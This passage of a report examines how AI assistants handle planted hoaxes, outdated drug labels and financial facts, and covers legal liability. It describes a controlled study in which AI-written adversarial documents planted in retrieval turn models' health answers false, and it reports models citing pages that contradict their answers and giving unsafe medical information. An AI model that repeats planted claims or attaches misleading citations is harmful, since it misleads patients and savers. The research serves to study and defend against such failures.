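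Other answers are good evidence that planted text can reach users. Nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests blue light, so Gemini must have got that detail from the planted pages or from the question. And a chatbot that produced the name from symptoms alone is very unlikely to have guessed it. But a few striking answers are not enough to estimate how often this happens, because they do not show how many other attempts ended with conjunctivitis.

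The dates also help show how the text got into the chatbots' answers. Companies finish collecting a model's training data months before release, so a model available in April 2024 is very unlikely to have learned a word that first appeared in March. The early answers probably came from live search, at least where they contained specific details. Any answers from before the last five days of April must have drawn on the blog posts or the question itself, because the first preprint was not yet online. The second preprint cannot have influenced any of the early answers. By 2025, newer models could also have learned the word in training. Asking the same model with its search tool switched off would help show whether an answer came from search or training. The difference matters because a company can block a web page from its search results within hours but cannot easily remove a false claim from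 a trained model.

After the Nature report, several assistants began giving corrected answers about bixonimania. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because by then a search would find news articles and an encyclopedia entry calling the disease a hoax. A fair retest would need another invented disease that had not yet been exposed.

There is better evidence that some newer models challenge nonsense. BullshitBench, the benchmark behind The Stack's article, uses real technical terms in questions that make no sense. Three AI judges decide whether each answer clearly rejects the question, partly recognises the problem or accepts it, according to Arena, a platform for comparing AI models. Towards the end of 2025, Anthropic's models began to challenge the questions more than 70% of the time, well ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. But the benchmark doesn't involve planting false pages for models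 to find. A model that rejects an absurd question based on its training alone might still accept it after finding a paper that supports its premise.

### Controlled tests with harmful documents

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful controlled experiment. The experiment used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, taken from two collections assembled for TREC, a long-running series of tests for search technology. Twenty-two questions concerned COVID-19 and 27 concerned general health, such as whether duct tape removes warts. Human assessors had already labelled web pages for each question as helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (contradicting the medical evidence).

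The study also added six kinds of adversarial documents, which AI models had written to look credible while misleading the reader. Some rephrased existing harmful pages, and others reversed the facts in helpful ones. For the most damaging kind, called "Liar", the AI received only the question and a wrong answer to argue for, and wrote the page from scratch.

Six models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three smaller open-weight systems) then answered the questions, first without any document and then with one document at a time. Another AI model judged whether each answer took the correct side. The table shows the percentage of answers that took the correct side when the question was neutrally worded.

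| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| One helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| One harmful page written by people | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| One "Liar" document | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

GPT-5 answered about four in five general health questions correctly, but it dropped nearly all of those answers after it was given one well-written false document. The other models' results were similar. The percentages for documents are less precise than they look, because 229 Liar documents covered only 27 questions, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error. False documents about COVID-19 misled the models less often. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the models more on this subject, which attracted so much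 public misinformation.

Adding a helpful document made GPT-4.1 more accurate, but it was still wrong more often than right. In one test, the model received a Liar document with a general health question whose wording already leaned towards the truth, and it answered correctly 1.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 39.1% with a helpful document placed before the Liar document and to 45.0% with one placed after it, so the order made little difference.

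With ten passages, the answers usually followed the majority. When eight were helpful and two were harmful or adversarial, GPT-4.1 got every general health question right if the wording was neutral. When eight came from Liar documents and two were helpful, it scored 4.35%, even with favourable wording. Judging by the percentages, this part of the study used only 23 general health questions, so 4.35% would be one correct answer.

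The study also let a standard ranking program choose the ten passages. More than nine in ten of its choices were adversarial, and GPT-4.1's score on neutral general health questions fell to 13.0%. The program chose from a collection with six adversarial documents for every helpful one, so over three quarters of the documents were adversarial. Few real searches about warfarin would draw on such a collection, so the result is a poor forecast for the open web.

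The wording of the question mattered most when the model had no document. Without one, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of general health questions correctly when the user's assumption was right and 66.7% when it was wrong, for example when the user said a doctor had recommended a treatment that does not work. One helpful page raised the 66.7% to 93.0%, while one harmful page cut it to 32.6%. The authors conclude that questions with a correct assumption always get the most accurate answers, followed by neutral ones, but their tables contain exceptions. With a helpful page on COVID-19, GPT-5 scored 86.0% when the user's assumption was right and 95.8% when it was wrong.

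These six models could not search for other sources, and the study did not test whether a real search engine would have found the documents. All six are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on the models people use in late 2026. Newer assistants may well compare sources more carefully, but they probably still need other sources to compare. For a common medicine, the web has thousands of sound pages to outnumber a planted one. For bixonimania there were none, because nobody writes a page to deny a disease that nobody has heard of. A fraudulent investment firm with a newly invented name has the same advantage, since its own website may at first be the only page about it.

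### Who answers for a planted falsehood

An AI company sued for negligence could not easily claim that planted pages were unforeseeable, because search engines have fought manipulation for decades and the details of this hoax have been public since April 2026. But a company can know that the web contains lies without being able to recognise each one. American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and severity of the harm it would prevent, so the company is at most legal risk from crude lies, which are the easiest to catch. Opening a page before repeating its claims takes a little computing time, and here it would have shown the model the words "made up". A chatbot can also tell the user in one sentence that its only sources are a blog and an unreviewed paper.

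The company has a better defence when the lie is careful, as in a Liar document, which contains no jokes. A model that read the whole document might still treat it as true. The patient could reply that the assistant should have looked for the disease in an established medical reference. Restricting the sources that the assistant searches would be a stronger precaution, but it can also fail, because a peer-reviewed journal was one of the sources for bixonimania for 16 months.

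American courts have faced a similar problem with poisoned medicines. In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking Tylenol capsules that an unknown person had laced with cyanide. A federal judge rejected the claim against the manufacturer in 1988, largely because its tamper-resistant packaging already exceeded federal requirements. The company had to take precautions against a known threat, but it did not have to make poisoning impossible. An AI company would find it harder to point to an accepted standard, because no regulator has set one for screening web pages. It would also have to explain why its system missed a fabrication that was labelled as one.

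The company might argue instead that the liar caused the harm. In the United States, a third party's deliberate wrongdoing can break the chain of causation, but generally not when the risk of that wrongdoing is the reason the defendant should have taken care. English law is more reluctant to hold anyone responsible for failing to stop another person's deliberate act, but it does hold people responsible for harm they themselves cause. The company would say that it only failed to stop a liar, but the patient could reply, more persuasively, that the assistant itself made the false statement to someone who would never have found the preprint.

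The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter on this point. If a court accepts that wrong advice can make software defective, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability. The directive's preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines, including Google Search and Bing, to assess and reduce serious risks to public health, and to consider how deliberate manipulation of their services adds to those risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for a breach, even if no patient has been harmed. Users can also seek compensation for losses that a breach caused, but few could prove that a poor risk assessment injured them.

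The person who plants a falsehood can share the blame. Many American courts accept that someone who knowingly makes a false statement can be liable for a resulting injury if they should realise that the statement is likely to lead people into physical danger. For financial loss, fraud can cover a lie that the speaker has reason to expect others will pass on, and a planted page fits that description. English law on deceit requires the speaker to intend the victim, or a group that includes the victim, to act on the lie. Another English rule comes from an 1897 case, in which a man falsely told a woman as a practical joke that her husband had been badly hurt, and had to compensate her when she fell ill. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court limited that rule to conduct directed at the victim and meant to cause physical harm or severe distress, so it would not cover a hoax aimed at chatbots in general.

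A case against Osmanovic Thunström would be weak under most of these rules. She did not want patients to believe her, and she wrote warnings that any human reader could see. The strongest argument against her is that she published the papers to find out whether AI systems would repeat them, so she could foresee that the claims might spread without the warnings. A seller of blue-light glasses who planted the same papers would have no such defence and would also be engaging in a misleading practice. EU and UK law both ban, in all circumstances, false claims that a product cures an illness.

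Preprints.org attached a notice to both papers disclaiming responsibility for any injury resulting from their ideas or instructions. A patient who saw only the chatbot's answer never agreed to that notice. Section 230 in the United States gives the server better protection, as do EU rules that shield a host until it learns that material is illegal. A false paper about eyelids may not be illegal, so the server could keep the EU protection even after learning that the paper is false.

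If an English court found both the AI company and the person who planted the false information liable for the same injury, the patient could recover the full amount from either, and the company could then seek a contribution from that person. Many American states limit the liability of some or all defendants to their own share of the fault. Some of these states let a jury assign fault to someone who is not in court, so a patient could win against the AI company and still not recover the share assigned to an anonymous hoaxer.

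## Medication and dosing questions: changed drug labels and unsupported citations

Unlike bixonimania, a prescription medicine has an official label that anyone can read online. In the United States the manufacturer drafts the label and the FDA approves it. It lists doses, warnings and interactions, and it changes as new risks emerge. If a label changes after a model is trained, the training data contains only the old version, so the model has to find the new label and read the relevant section. In October 2026 Walters and colleagues published the most direct test of whether assistants do this, which also covered company results and other facts that go out of date.

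### Questions built from facts that had changed

The study used 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff any of the models' makers had reported. Of these, 62 came from FDA labels. Another 52 were financial, such as a company's latest quarterly revenue, and 13 concerned senior executives at large American companies. The researchers checked these against company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the other facts were athletes' transfers and the deaths of well-known people. Every fact has an old value and a current one, so outdated answers are easy to recognise.

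The list of recent major changes on a prescription label gives the section and month of each change. The study's software used this list to find changed sections, then compared each one with an archived copy from before the cutoff. A clause that appeared only in the new text became a test fact, unless general medical knowledge was enough to answer the question. An AI model rewrote each clause as a short claim, and the researchers checked every rewrite.

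The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models and available to free ChatGPT users, with OpenAI's own web search. They then gave Luna and five open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same lists of ten search results. An ordinary search had put the right page in the top ten for about 72% of the facts. The researchers added the right page to the other lists, so this part of the study measures accuracy only when the right page is among the results. A real user's search may miss that page, although a live assistant can search again.

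With OpenAI's search tool, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of episodes, yet 93.5% of its answers to plain questions were correct, excluding the times it declined to answer. This is possible because a search snippet often contains the answer, though it rarely does for drug labels.

| Subject | Snippets contained the current fact | Snippets contained the outdated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Drug labels | 5 of 62 (8%) | 0 of 62 (0%) |
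| Company finances | 45 of 50 (90%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Senior executives | 9 of 13 (69%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Athletes' clubs | 34 of 47 (72%) | 33 of 47 (70%) |

The count for labels is strict, since a snippet had to contain all the key terms of the new clause. Even so, an assistant that relied on these snippets would usually have had no sign that the label had changed. Walters and colleagues do not report accuracy on label questions separately, so their data show that snippets are a poor basis for answers about labels, but not how often Luna got them wrong.

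### One label change, from search to answer

The drug in this example is invented, but the steps follow the study's design. Suppose people with gout usually take 100 mg of a tablet each day. In April 2026 the manufacturer adds a sentence to the dosing section of the label saying that patients who also take clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, should take no more than 50 mg. In August a patient who takes the tablet gets a prescription for clarithromycin and asks an assistant whether to change the tablet's dose.

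The assistant searches for the two drugs and gets ten results. The second is a pharmacy's page from 2024, whose snippet gives the usual dose of 100 mg. The fourth is the official label, with a snippet about what the drug treats. Neither snippet mentions clarithromycin. If the model stops here, it will probably combine the pharmacy's figure with what it learned in training and tell the patient to carry on as before.

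A patient's chance of catching the error also depends on which page the answer cites. The pharmacy's old page will seem to confirm the answer, while a patient who reads far enough into the official label will find the sentence that contradicts it. Walters and colleagues would call only the citation to the label unfaithful, because they reserve that word for citations to pages that contradict the answer.

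A model that opens the label still has to find one sentence in a very long document. The study's tools returned pages in blocks of 40,000 characters and let the model search within them. Even after finding the sentence, the model does not always use it over what it learned in training. The researchers examined the internal workings of three of the open-weight models as they answered questions about footballers and basketball players who had changed club. Even when the models answered wrongly, adding the player's current Wikipedia page strengthened the new club as a candidate answer, but it did not weaken the old one enough. Nobody has run the same analysis on drug labels, where the answer is a whole clause and much harder to trace.

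### What made the answers more accurate

Without search, the models judged claims about changed facts correctly about half the time, little better than guessing. Search helped most, raising their accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points.

Opening pages also seemed to help. Across all the models, 6.4% of answers written from snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. Some of this gap reflects differences between models, since the least accurate one, qwen3-8b, opened no page in 76% of episodes. Luna opened pages far more often with the study's tools than with OpenAI's, opening none in only 9.9% of episodes, but its accuracy on plain questions was slightly lower, at 91.8%. The two set-ups used different search engines, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opening pages either.

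A better test put the right page in the prompt. On 50 outdated claims about athletes, Google's gemma-4-31b accepted 14 when it had to find the page in a list and none when the page was in the prompt. The number fell from 11 to 1 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and from 16 to 8 for qwen3-8b. Asking the models to cite their sources made almost no difference. About a quarter of failed checks on lists of facts succeeded when the question was repeated after each opened page. Checking these lists is much like checking an old medicine leaflet line by line.

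The fixed answer format probably made the models look better than they would in an ordinary chat. Most prompts asked for a verdict and allowed the model to reply that it could not verify the claim. In a separate check without web search, adding this instruction cut Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points.

On company facts, the assistant is more likely to pick the wrong figure than to fail to find the right one. Search snippets contained the current financial figure for 90% of the facts and the old one for 44%. PayPal, for example, replaced its chief executive, Alex Chriss, with Enrique Lores on 1 March 2026. In August the researchers asked Luna to check the claim that Chriss was chief executive. Luna limited its search to PayPal's site and included Chriss's name, which made old pages about him likely results. It received 18 results, opened none, confirmed the claim and linked to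 an outdated article.

### Links that do not support the statement

When the researchers asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with six of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers. Checking the link would therefore have caught many of these errors, though it would not have helped in the PayPal case.

Only 2.6% of Luna's graded answers in live search had an unfaithful citation. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions. About 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from its sources, and nearly half its answers had at least one unsupported statement. Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Wu's study counts a citation against the model if the page is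 silent on the point, while Walters's does not, because the page doesn't contradict it. Walters's study also had shorter answers, such as the name of a chief executive.

Wu and colleagues used an automated checker. An earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reported that GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time when it judged sources. That agreement is high enough to show that the problem is large, though the 30% figure could be off by several points.

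The unsupported statements also seem to cluster. The study collected 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, about ten for each answer. With only five statements per answer, each failing independently 30% of the time, about 17% of answers would be fully supported, but just over half were. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in a medical answer therefore has good reason to distrust the others.

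Systems newer than GPT-4o have similar trouble. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions and checked whether the papers they cited supported their claims. For DeepSeek-V4, 41.2% of citations gave full support, 45.8% gave partial support and 13.1% were to the wrong paper. Qwen3.6 did worse, with 29.8% giving full support. The AI judges saw only each paper's title and abstract, so they may have marked down claims that the full text supports. Patients' questions should also be easier to source than these research questions.

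A linked source can also support the statement but not suit the reader. For example, a label for adults may support a dose that would harm a child. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it suits the user's situation.

When an assistant answers from memory instead of search results, its mistakes may tend to understate a drug's risks. According to *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026), general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits. FDA labels do not show this imbalance. A model that learned about drugs mainly from general prose could therefore be better at recalling what a tablet treats than who should avoid it.

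### When the documents disagree

Opening more pages can bring in older advice that conflicts with the current label. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, tested this with official Australian leaflets on 1,476 medicines. They turned the leaflets' headings into questions, such as how to use a drug or what to do about other medicines. Five models answered from summaries of research articles published between 1975 and 2025, without searching the live web. The researchers then compared the answers with the leaflets.

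Each model answered using the five summaries most similar to the question, then the five that most contradicted the other summaries, and then the five that contradicted them least. Javadi and colleagues report that the contradictory summaries lowered the average score by 18.2%, but their table shows a drop of about 13%. Scores also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory summaries, so most of the drop seems to come from using less relevant documents, with contradiction adding only a little.

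The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the leaflet, so an answer telling patients to take a tablet with alcohol would score almost the same as one telling them not to. The models were also small or old, and one was tiny. This is weak evidence about patient safety. The experiments with planted documents by Amirshahi and colleagues are a much better guide to how conflicting pages can affect answers.

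### When the question needs correcting

Some dosing questions cannot be answered safely as asked. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) collected 230 questions from Reddit about over-the-counter medicines, and two people classified each one using the official dosing rules. The right answer was no for 114 questions and yes for 74. The other 42 lacked necessary information or required a doctor's judgement. For example, one person wanted to take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg had not worked well enough. The answer depends on when the person took the first dose, so an assistant would have to ask even if it had the correct label.

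Benchmarks can discourage this kind of caution. *FDARxBench* (2026), which tests models on FDA drug labels, counts an answer as correct only if it contains the same key numbers as the reference answer. A vague reply such as "take the drug as directed" usually counts as no attempt. This is sensible for testing knowledge of labels, but a developer who optimised for it alone might get a model that gives a number when it should first ask a question.

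Other questions contain a false premise, like the one about the £25,000 ISA allowance. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum to which verified clinicians had responded by correcting the patient's assumption instead of answering directly. In one example based on such cases, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red toe after stubbing it and asks how to remove a splinter. Foot infections can become serious quickly in people with diabetes, so she needs someone to examine the toe urgently. GPT-5 warned her about infection and then explained how she could deal with the splinter herself.

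The study tested five models on 100 questions. The table shows how often three of them corrected at least one mistaken assumption and how often they still gave the information a doctor would have withheld. The last two columns show the same measures after the researchers added five passages from a medical collection to each question.

| Model | Corrected | Still answered | Corrected, with passages | Still answered, with passages |
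|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 69% | 49% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% | 36% | 43% |

GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61 of its 100 answers, since 88 and 73 add up to 161. Physicians read ten of the answers in which it corrected the patient and found that in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text, so a patient in a hurry could easily skip it.

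The medical passages made the models less likely to correct the patient, but also less likely to give the unsafe information. Perhaps the models wrote more about the passages and less about the question. The researchers did not test live web search, so an assistant that searches the web might behave differently. Even when the researchers told the models exactly which assumptions were false, GPT-5 gave the unsafe information in 60% of cases and Claude in 33%. Finding the mistake is therefore not enough, and developers would also have to train models to leave some questions unanswered.

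These results have some weaknesses. GPT-5 helped select the questions and graded the answers, although it agreed with physicians 93% of the time and a different AI judge gave similar results. The clinicians on Reddit may sometimes have been wrong. Every question needed correcting, so the study did not measure how often a model would needlessly correct a patient whose question was sound.

### Tests of drug information since 2023

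In April 2023, Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot, now called Copilot, which searched the web and linked to its sources. For *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, they asked it ten questions about each of the 50 most prescribed drugs in the United States and compared the 500 answers with drug information on Drugs.com. Many answers were good, but others lacked information or contained errors.

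News reports concentrated on the possible harm. According to Scimex's *Don't ditch your human GP for Dr Chatbot quite yet*, 54% of 20 rated answers agreed with the scientific consensus, 42% could lead to mild or moderate harm and 22% to severe harm or death. These percentages must count individual experts' ratings, since 54% of 20 answers is 10.8. The researchers had picked these 20 answers because they looked inaccurate, incomplete or risky, so the 22% does not estimate how often Copilot gave dangerous advice, although many people have read it that way. BMJ Group (2024), which publishes the journal, also reported that the chatbot often failed to identify why a patient was asking, a finding that has held up better.

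Later tests suggest that assistants are dependable on common facts and weaker when the answer depends on the patient. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, published in December 2025, tested the three assistants on Thai drug questions. ChatGPT was fully correct on general product information and side effects. All three did poorly on medicines for children, on supplements and on identifying drugs. Only Copilot cited web pages, which ranged from Britain's National Health Service to Pantip, a Thai discussion forum, and it gave the most incomplete answers. The test had only four questions in each category, too few to rank the assistants reliably, but it gives no sign that citing web pages made the answers more complete.

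### The bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the patient's doctors, describes the best-documented case of a patient harmed by a substitution. A 60-year-old man had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He began to hallucinate and tried to leave, and doctors held him in hospital against his will. He recovered over three weeks.

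The man's blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, so the poisoning is certain. The evidence about ChatGPT's role is much weaker because his doctors never saw the conversation. He told them that he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. They thought the answer had probably concerned another use, such as cleaning. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical products, so the statement could have been true in its original context.

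The doctors inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes his account believable but does not show what he read. The case report also does not mention web search. Version 3.5 did not search the web, while paying users of version 4.0 could do so for part of that period. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that a chatbot can contribute to a poisoning by leaving out context, but it provides very little evidence about search-grounded answers.

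Live Science asked OpenAI for comment for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. A spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service, which say that it does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment and that users should not rely on its output as their only source of truth.

### What an injured patient could claim

FDA labels are free, official and easy for software to read, so a company that lets its assistant answer dosing questions without checking them would struggle to argue that checking was too expensive. This gives a patient harmed by an outdated dose an advantage over one misled by a hoax. The company could still argue that the doctor or pharmacist should have caught the problem, and a court might divide the blame.

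American patients have a more helpful precedent than the mushroom encyclopedia case. Heather Hardin went blind and suffered other severe injuries after taking lamotrigine, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Her pharmacy's leaflet lacked a warning about serious rashes because a company called PDX had changed its software to let the pharmacy print a shortened version. PDX relied on the mushroom case, but in 2014 a California appeals court let Hardin's claim against it continue, noting that her complaint was about the software and not the information in the leaflet. Claimants against AI companies need to draw the same distinction. The precedent can help them bring a claim, but the court did not decide whether PDX was liable.

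The man with bromide poisoning would have a harder case. Without the conversation, he could not prove what ChatGPT wrote or whether it mentioned eating bromide. A saved copy of the chat, the most useful thing an injured user can keep, might have helped him. OpenAI would also blame him for experimenting on himself for three months. Many American states reduce compensation by the claimant's share of the fault, and many deny it to someone who was mostly to blame.

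OpenAI's terms would protect it less in some countries than in others. In the UK, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. A warning can still support the argument that the user was unreasonable to rely on the answer, but that argument is weaker when the same answer goes on to give detailed instructions, as GPT-5's did in the splinter example.

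Consumer regulators could act on unsupported citations before anyone is hurt. A link beside a medical statement implies that the linked page supports it. If about 30% of the statements aren't supported, the FTC could argue that the links are deceptive, since readers use them to decide whether to trust the service. OpenAI would reply that it tells users citations can be wrong. American regulators generally don't accept that a disclaimer elsewhere corrects a misleading overall impression, but they have yet to apply this principle to links in an AI answer.

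## Consumer tests of answers on savings, investment and debt

Savings rates change much more often than drug labels, and no official page lists them all. Tax rules and debt procedures change less often, but they differ between countries and depend on the person's circumstances. Which? has run two large tests of how assistants handle questions on these topics, the first as part of a test of consumer questions of all kinds and the second on money alone.

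### How Which? ran the tests

In September 2025 researchers asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel, using a UK internet address and a clean browser each time. Which? experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility mostly meant giving clear warnings, such as advice to see a professional. Perplexity scored 71% overall, Google's AI Overviews 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. Only 28 of the 40 questions produced an AI Overview, so Which? adjusted the AI Overviews score in proportion. The adjustment is fair only if the 12 questions that didn't produce one were about as hard as the rest.

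The second test, published in July 2026, used the free versions of five tools. Which? chose 15 questions from popular searches about pensions, debt, investing, saving, insurance, equity release, tax and mortgages. Its in-house specialists marked the answers in their own subjects, giving up to 20 marks on each of five criteria.

| Criterion | Gemini | Copilot | AI Overviews | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
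|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Honesty | 69% | 69% | 69% | 65% | 69% |
| Relevance and usefulness | 67% | 66% | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| Clarity and context | 70% | 71% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
| Ethical responsibility | 69% | 60% | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Overall | 68% | 66% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

An accuracy score of 58% means that the average answer earned 11.6 marks out of 20, not that 42% of the answers were wrong. An answer could lose marks for one bad figure or several small slips. The overall score is a plain average of the five criteria, so accuracy counts for a fifth of it.

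Perplexity fell from first place to joint last between the two tests, and the other four tools also scored lower the second time. The tests differed, so the lower scores do not show that the tools got worse. The first test covered four subjects and the second only one, which may be harder. Which? also changed the criteria, adding honesty and merging relevance with usefulness. A fair comparison would need the same questions and markers.

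Even the ranking within the second test is uncertain. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst tools is nine points, or 1.8 marks per question, and markers can easily differ by more than that. When five journalists graded chatbot answers for the American personal finance site Money (2025), their grades for the same answer were sometimes two letters apart. However, Laughlin reports that Gemini beat AI Overviews on the money questions in the first test, and it beat them again in the second.

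### What went wrong, and what it could cost

The £25,000 ISA question was one of several in the first test that contained a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the allowance, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the surplus £5,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules by paying too much into ISAs.

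That error would probably cost the saver little in tax, though correcting it might be more trouble. A single provider would normally refuse deposits above £20,000, so the saver would have to use two. The tax authority, HMRC, could then remove the tax exemption on the extra £5,000. At 3.76%, the average rate on one-year cash ISAs in March 2026, that money would earn £188 a year. Most people would owe no tax on it, because basic-rate and higher-rate taxpayers can earn at least £500 of interest tax-free outside an ISA. Someone in the top tax band, who has no such allowance, would owe about £85.

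Out-of-date information caused some of the other errors. When asked about capital gains tax, Copilot and AI Overviews quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024. If they gave the old rates for shares (10% and 20%, now 18% and 24%), a basic-rate taxpayer with a taxable gain of £7,000 would expect a bill of £700 and receive one for £1,260. HMRC's online tax return would probably catch the error, but by then the person would have sold the shares and might have spent the money. ChatGPT also directed people looking for lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, though that mistake would probably waste only a few hours.

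In March 2026 a savings writer at Which? tested the free version of ChatGPT and compared its answers with data from Moneyfacts, a company that tracks rates. ChatGPT gave the rate on a Marcus account as 4.5% when it was 3.75%, a difference of £37.50 a year on £5,000. It recommended a Chase account without mentioning that the 4.5% rate would fall to 2.25% when a temporary bonus ended. It also gave the limit of the UK's deposit protection scheme as £85,000, although this had risen to £120,000 three months earlier. ChatGPT repeated the old limit when the writer asked about it directly, and gave the right one only when he asked for its source.

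Which? found the wrong limit especially worrying, but it would only lead a saver with £100,000 to split the money between two banks unnecessarily. ChatGPT's assumption that every provider belonged to the scheme was more dangerous, because a saver could lose everything if an uncovered firm failed.

In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Josh Wilson, who ran the second test, told Rowe that chatbots struggle to tell which information is the latest. Walters and colleagues found the same weakness with company results, where old and new figures often appeared side by side in the search snippets. From April 2027, savers under 65 will be able to put only £12,000 a year into cash ISAs, which will make thousands of pages out of date.

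Outdated web pages cannot explain every error. When researchers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT recommended an account that did not exist. Copilot gave inaccurate rates, and the other three tools failed to find the best ones. A saver who looked for the invented account would normally find nothing and lose only time.

Some answers applied American rules. The travel insurance question deliberately didn't mention the UK, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all struggled with it. The investment answers also focused heavily on the US, and several omitted basic points such as the risks of investing and the usual advice to hold shares for at least five years. Wilson said the answers were much better when the question mentioned the UK. The tools may have had a clue to the country even when the question didn't name it. In Money's test, ChatGPT inferred that the researchers were in Queens,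 New York, although they had switched off location access in the browser. They were in Brooklyn, so the inference was still accurate enough to identify which country's tax rules applied.

The tools cited government sites, Which? itself and social media. ChatGPT linked to a Reddit thread about council tax reductions. AI Overviews cited an Instagram reel on how many ISAs a person can have, and an American enthusiast's YouTube video promoting shares. Some tools also linked to paid services, such as tax-refund firms and a company that buys homes quickly for cash. Citing a good source did not guarantee a good answer. In the first test, Copilot listed Which? as a source for a travel question but gave different advice.

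The most expensive errors in the first test may have been about consumer rights. All the tools suggested that passengers could claim compensation for a delay or cancellation only if the airline was at fault. In fact, the airline has to prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption and that it could not reasonably have avoided it. A passenger who believed the tools might give up a claim worth up to £520. AI Overviews and Meta AI told people with slow broadband that they could leave any contract without a penalty, but this right applies only with providers that have signed a voluntary code. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract.

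### What the companies said

Google objected that the second test was based on "just 15 queries, which is not a representative sample size", and said it had not been able to see the searches or answers. Fifteen queries are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If a tool made a serious mistake on three of 15 randomly chosen questions, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. But Which? chose questions that many people ask, and an error such as a wrong tax rate is still an error in a small sample. Wilson made a similar point to Rowe, arguing that even if only one user in 20 got answers like these, the scope for harm would be enormous.

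Google also said its products recommend professionals on sensitive subjects and remind people to check information. Gemini scored highest for ethical responsibility in the second test, with just over two-thirds of the marks. Laughlin was surprised by how rarely the tools in the first test recommended a professional on legal and financial questions.

OpenAI said that its own tests with search enabled produced different results from those Which? described. It gave no figures, but the claim is plausible, since a model without search has no access to this month's savings rates. Some of ChatGPT's answers may therefore not have been search-grounded, though others clearly were, because they cited American websites on travel insurance and Reddit on council tax. OpenAI had already advised people to select the search tool when Which? published its first test. If search makes such a difference, a company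 could reasonably turn it on automatically for questions about current rates instead of expecting savers to find the setting.

Microsoft said that Copilot combines several web sources and links to them, and that it encourages people to verify what they read. Meta did not comment on the first test. Perplexity did not respond to either test, apart from an automated email reply to Laughlin in 2025 saying the message had been passed on.

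Someone who lost money might have a stronger legal claim if they had paid for the assistant. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service to a consumer under a contract must use reasonable care and skill, and it cannot exclude this duty in its terms. A customer can claim financial losses that a breach caused, which avoids the main obstacle to a negligence claim over money. ChatGPT's paying subscribers might therefore have a claim, though no court seems to have applied this duty to an AI answer. Which? tested free versions in 2026. To decide whether their users had a contract, an English court would ask whether they had given the company anything in return, such as their data. Even with a contract, few people would go to court over £37.50.

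### Tests of investment advice in other countries

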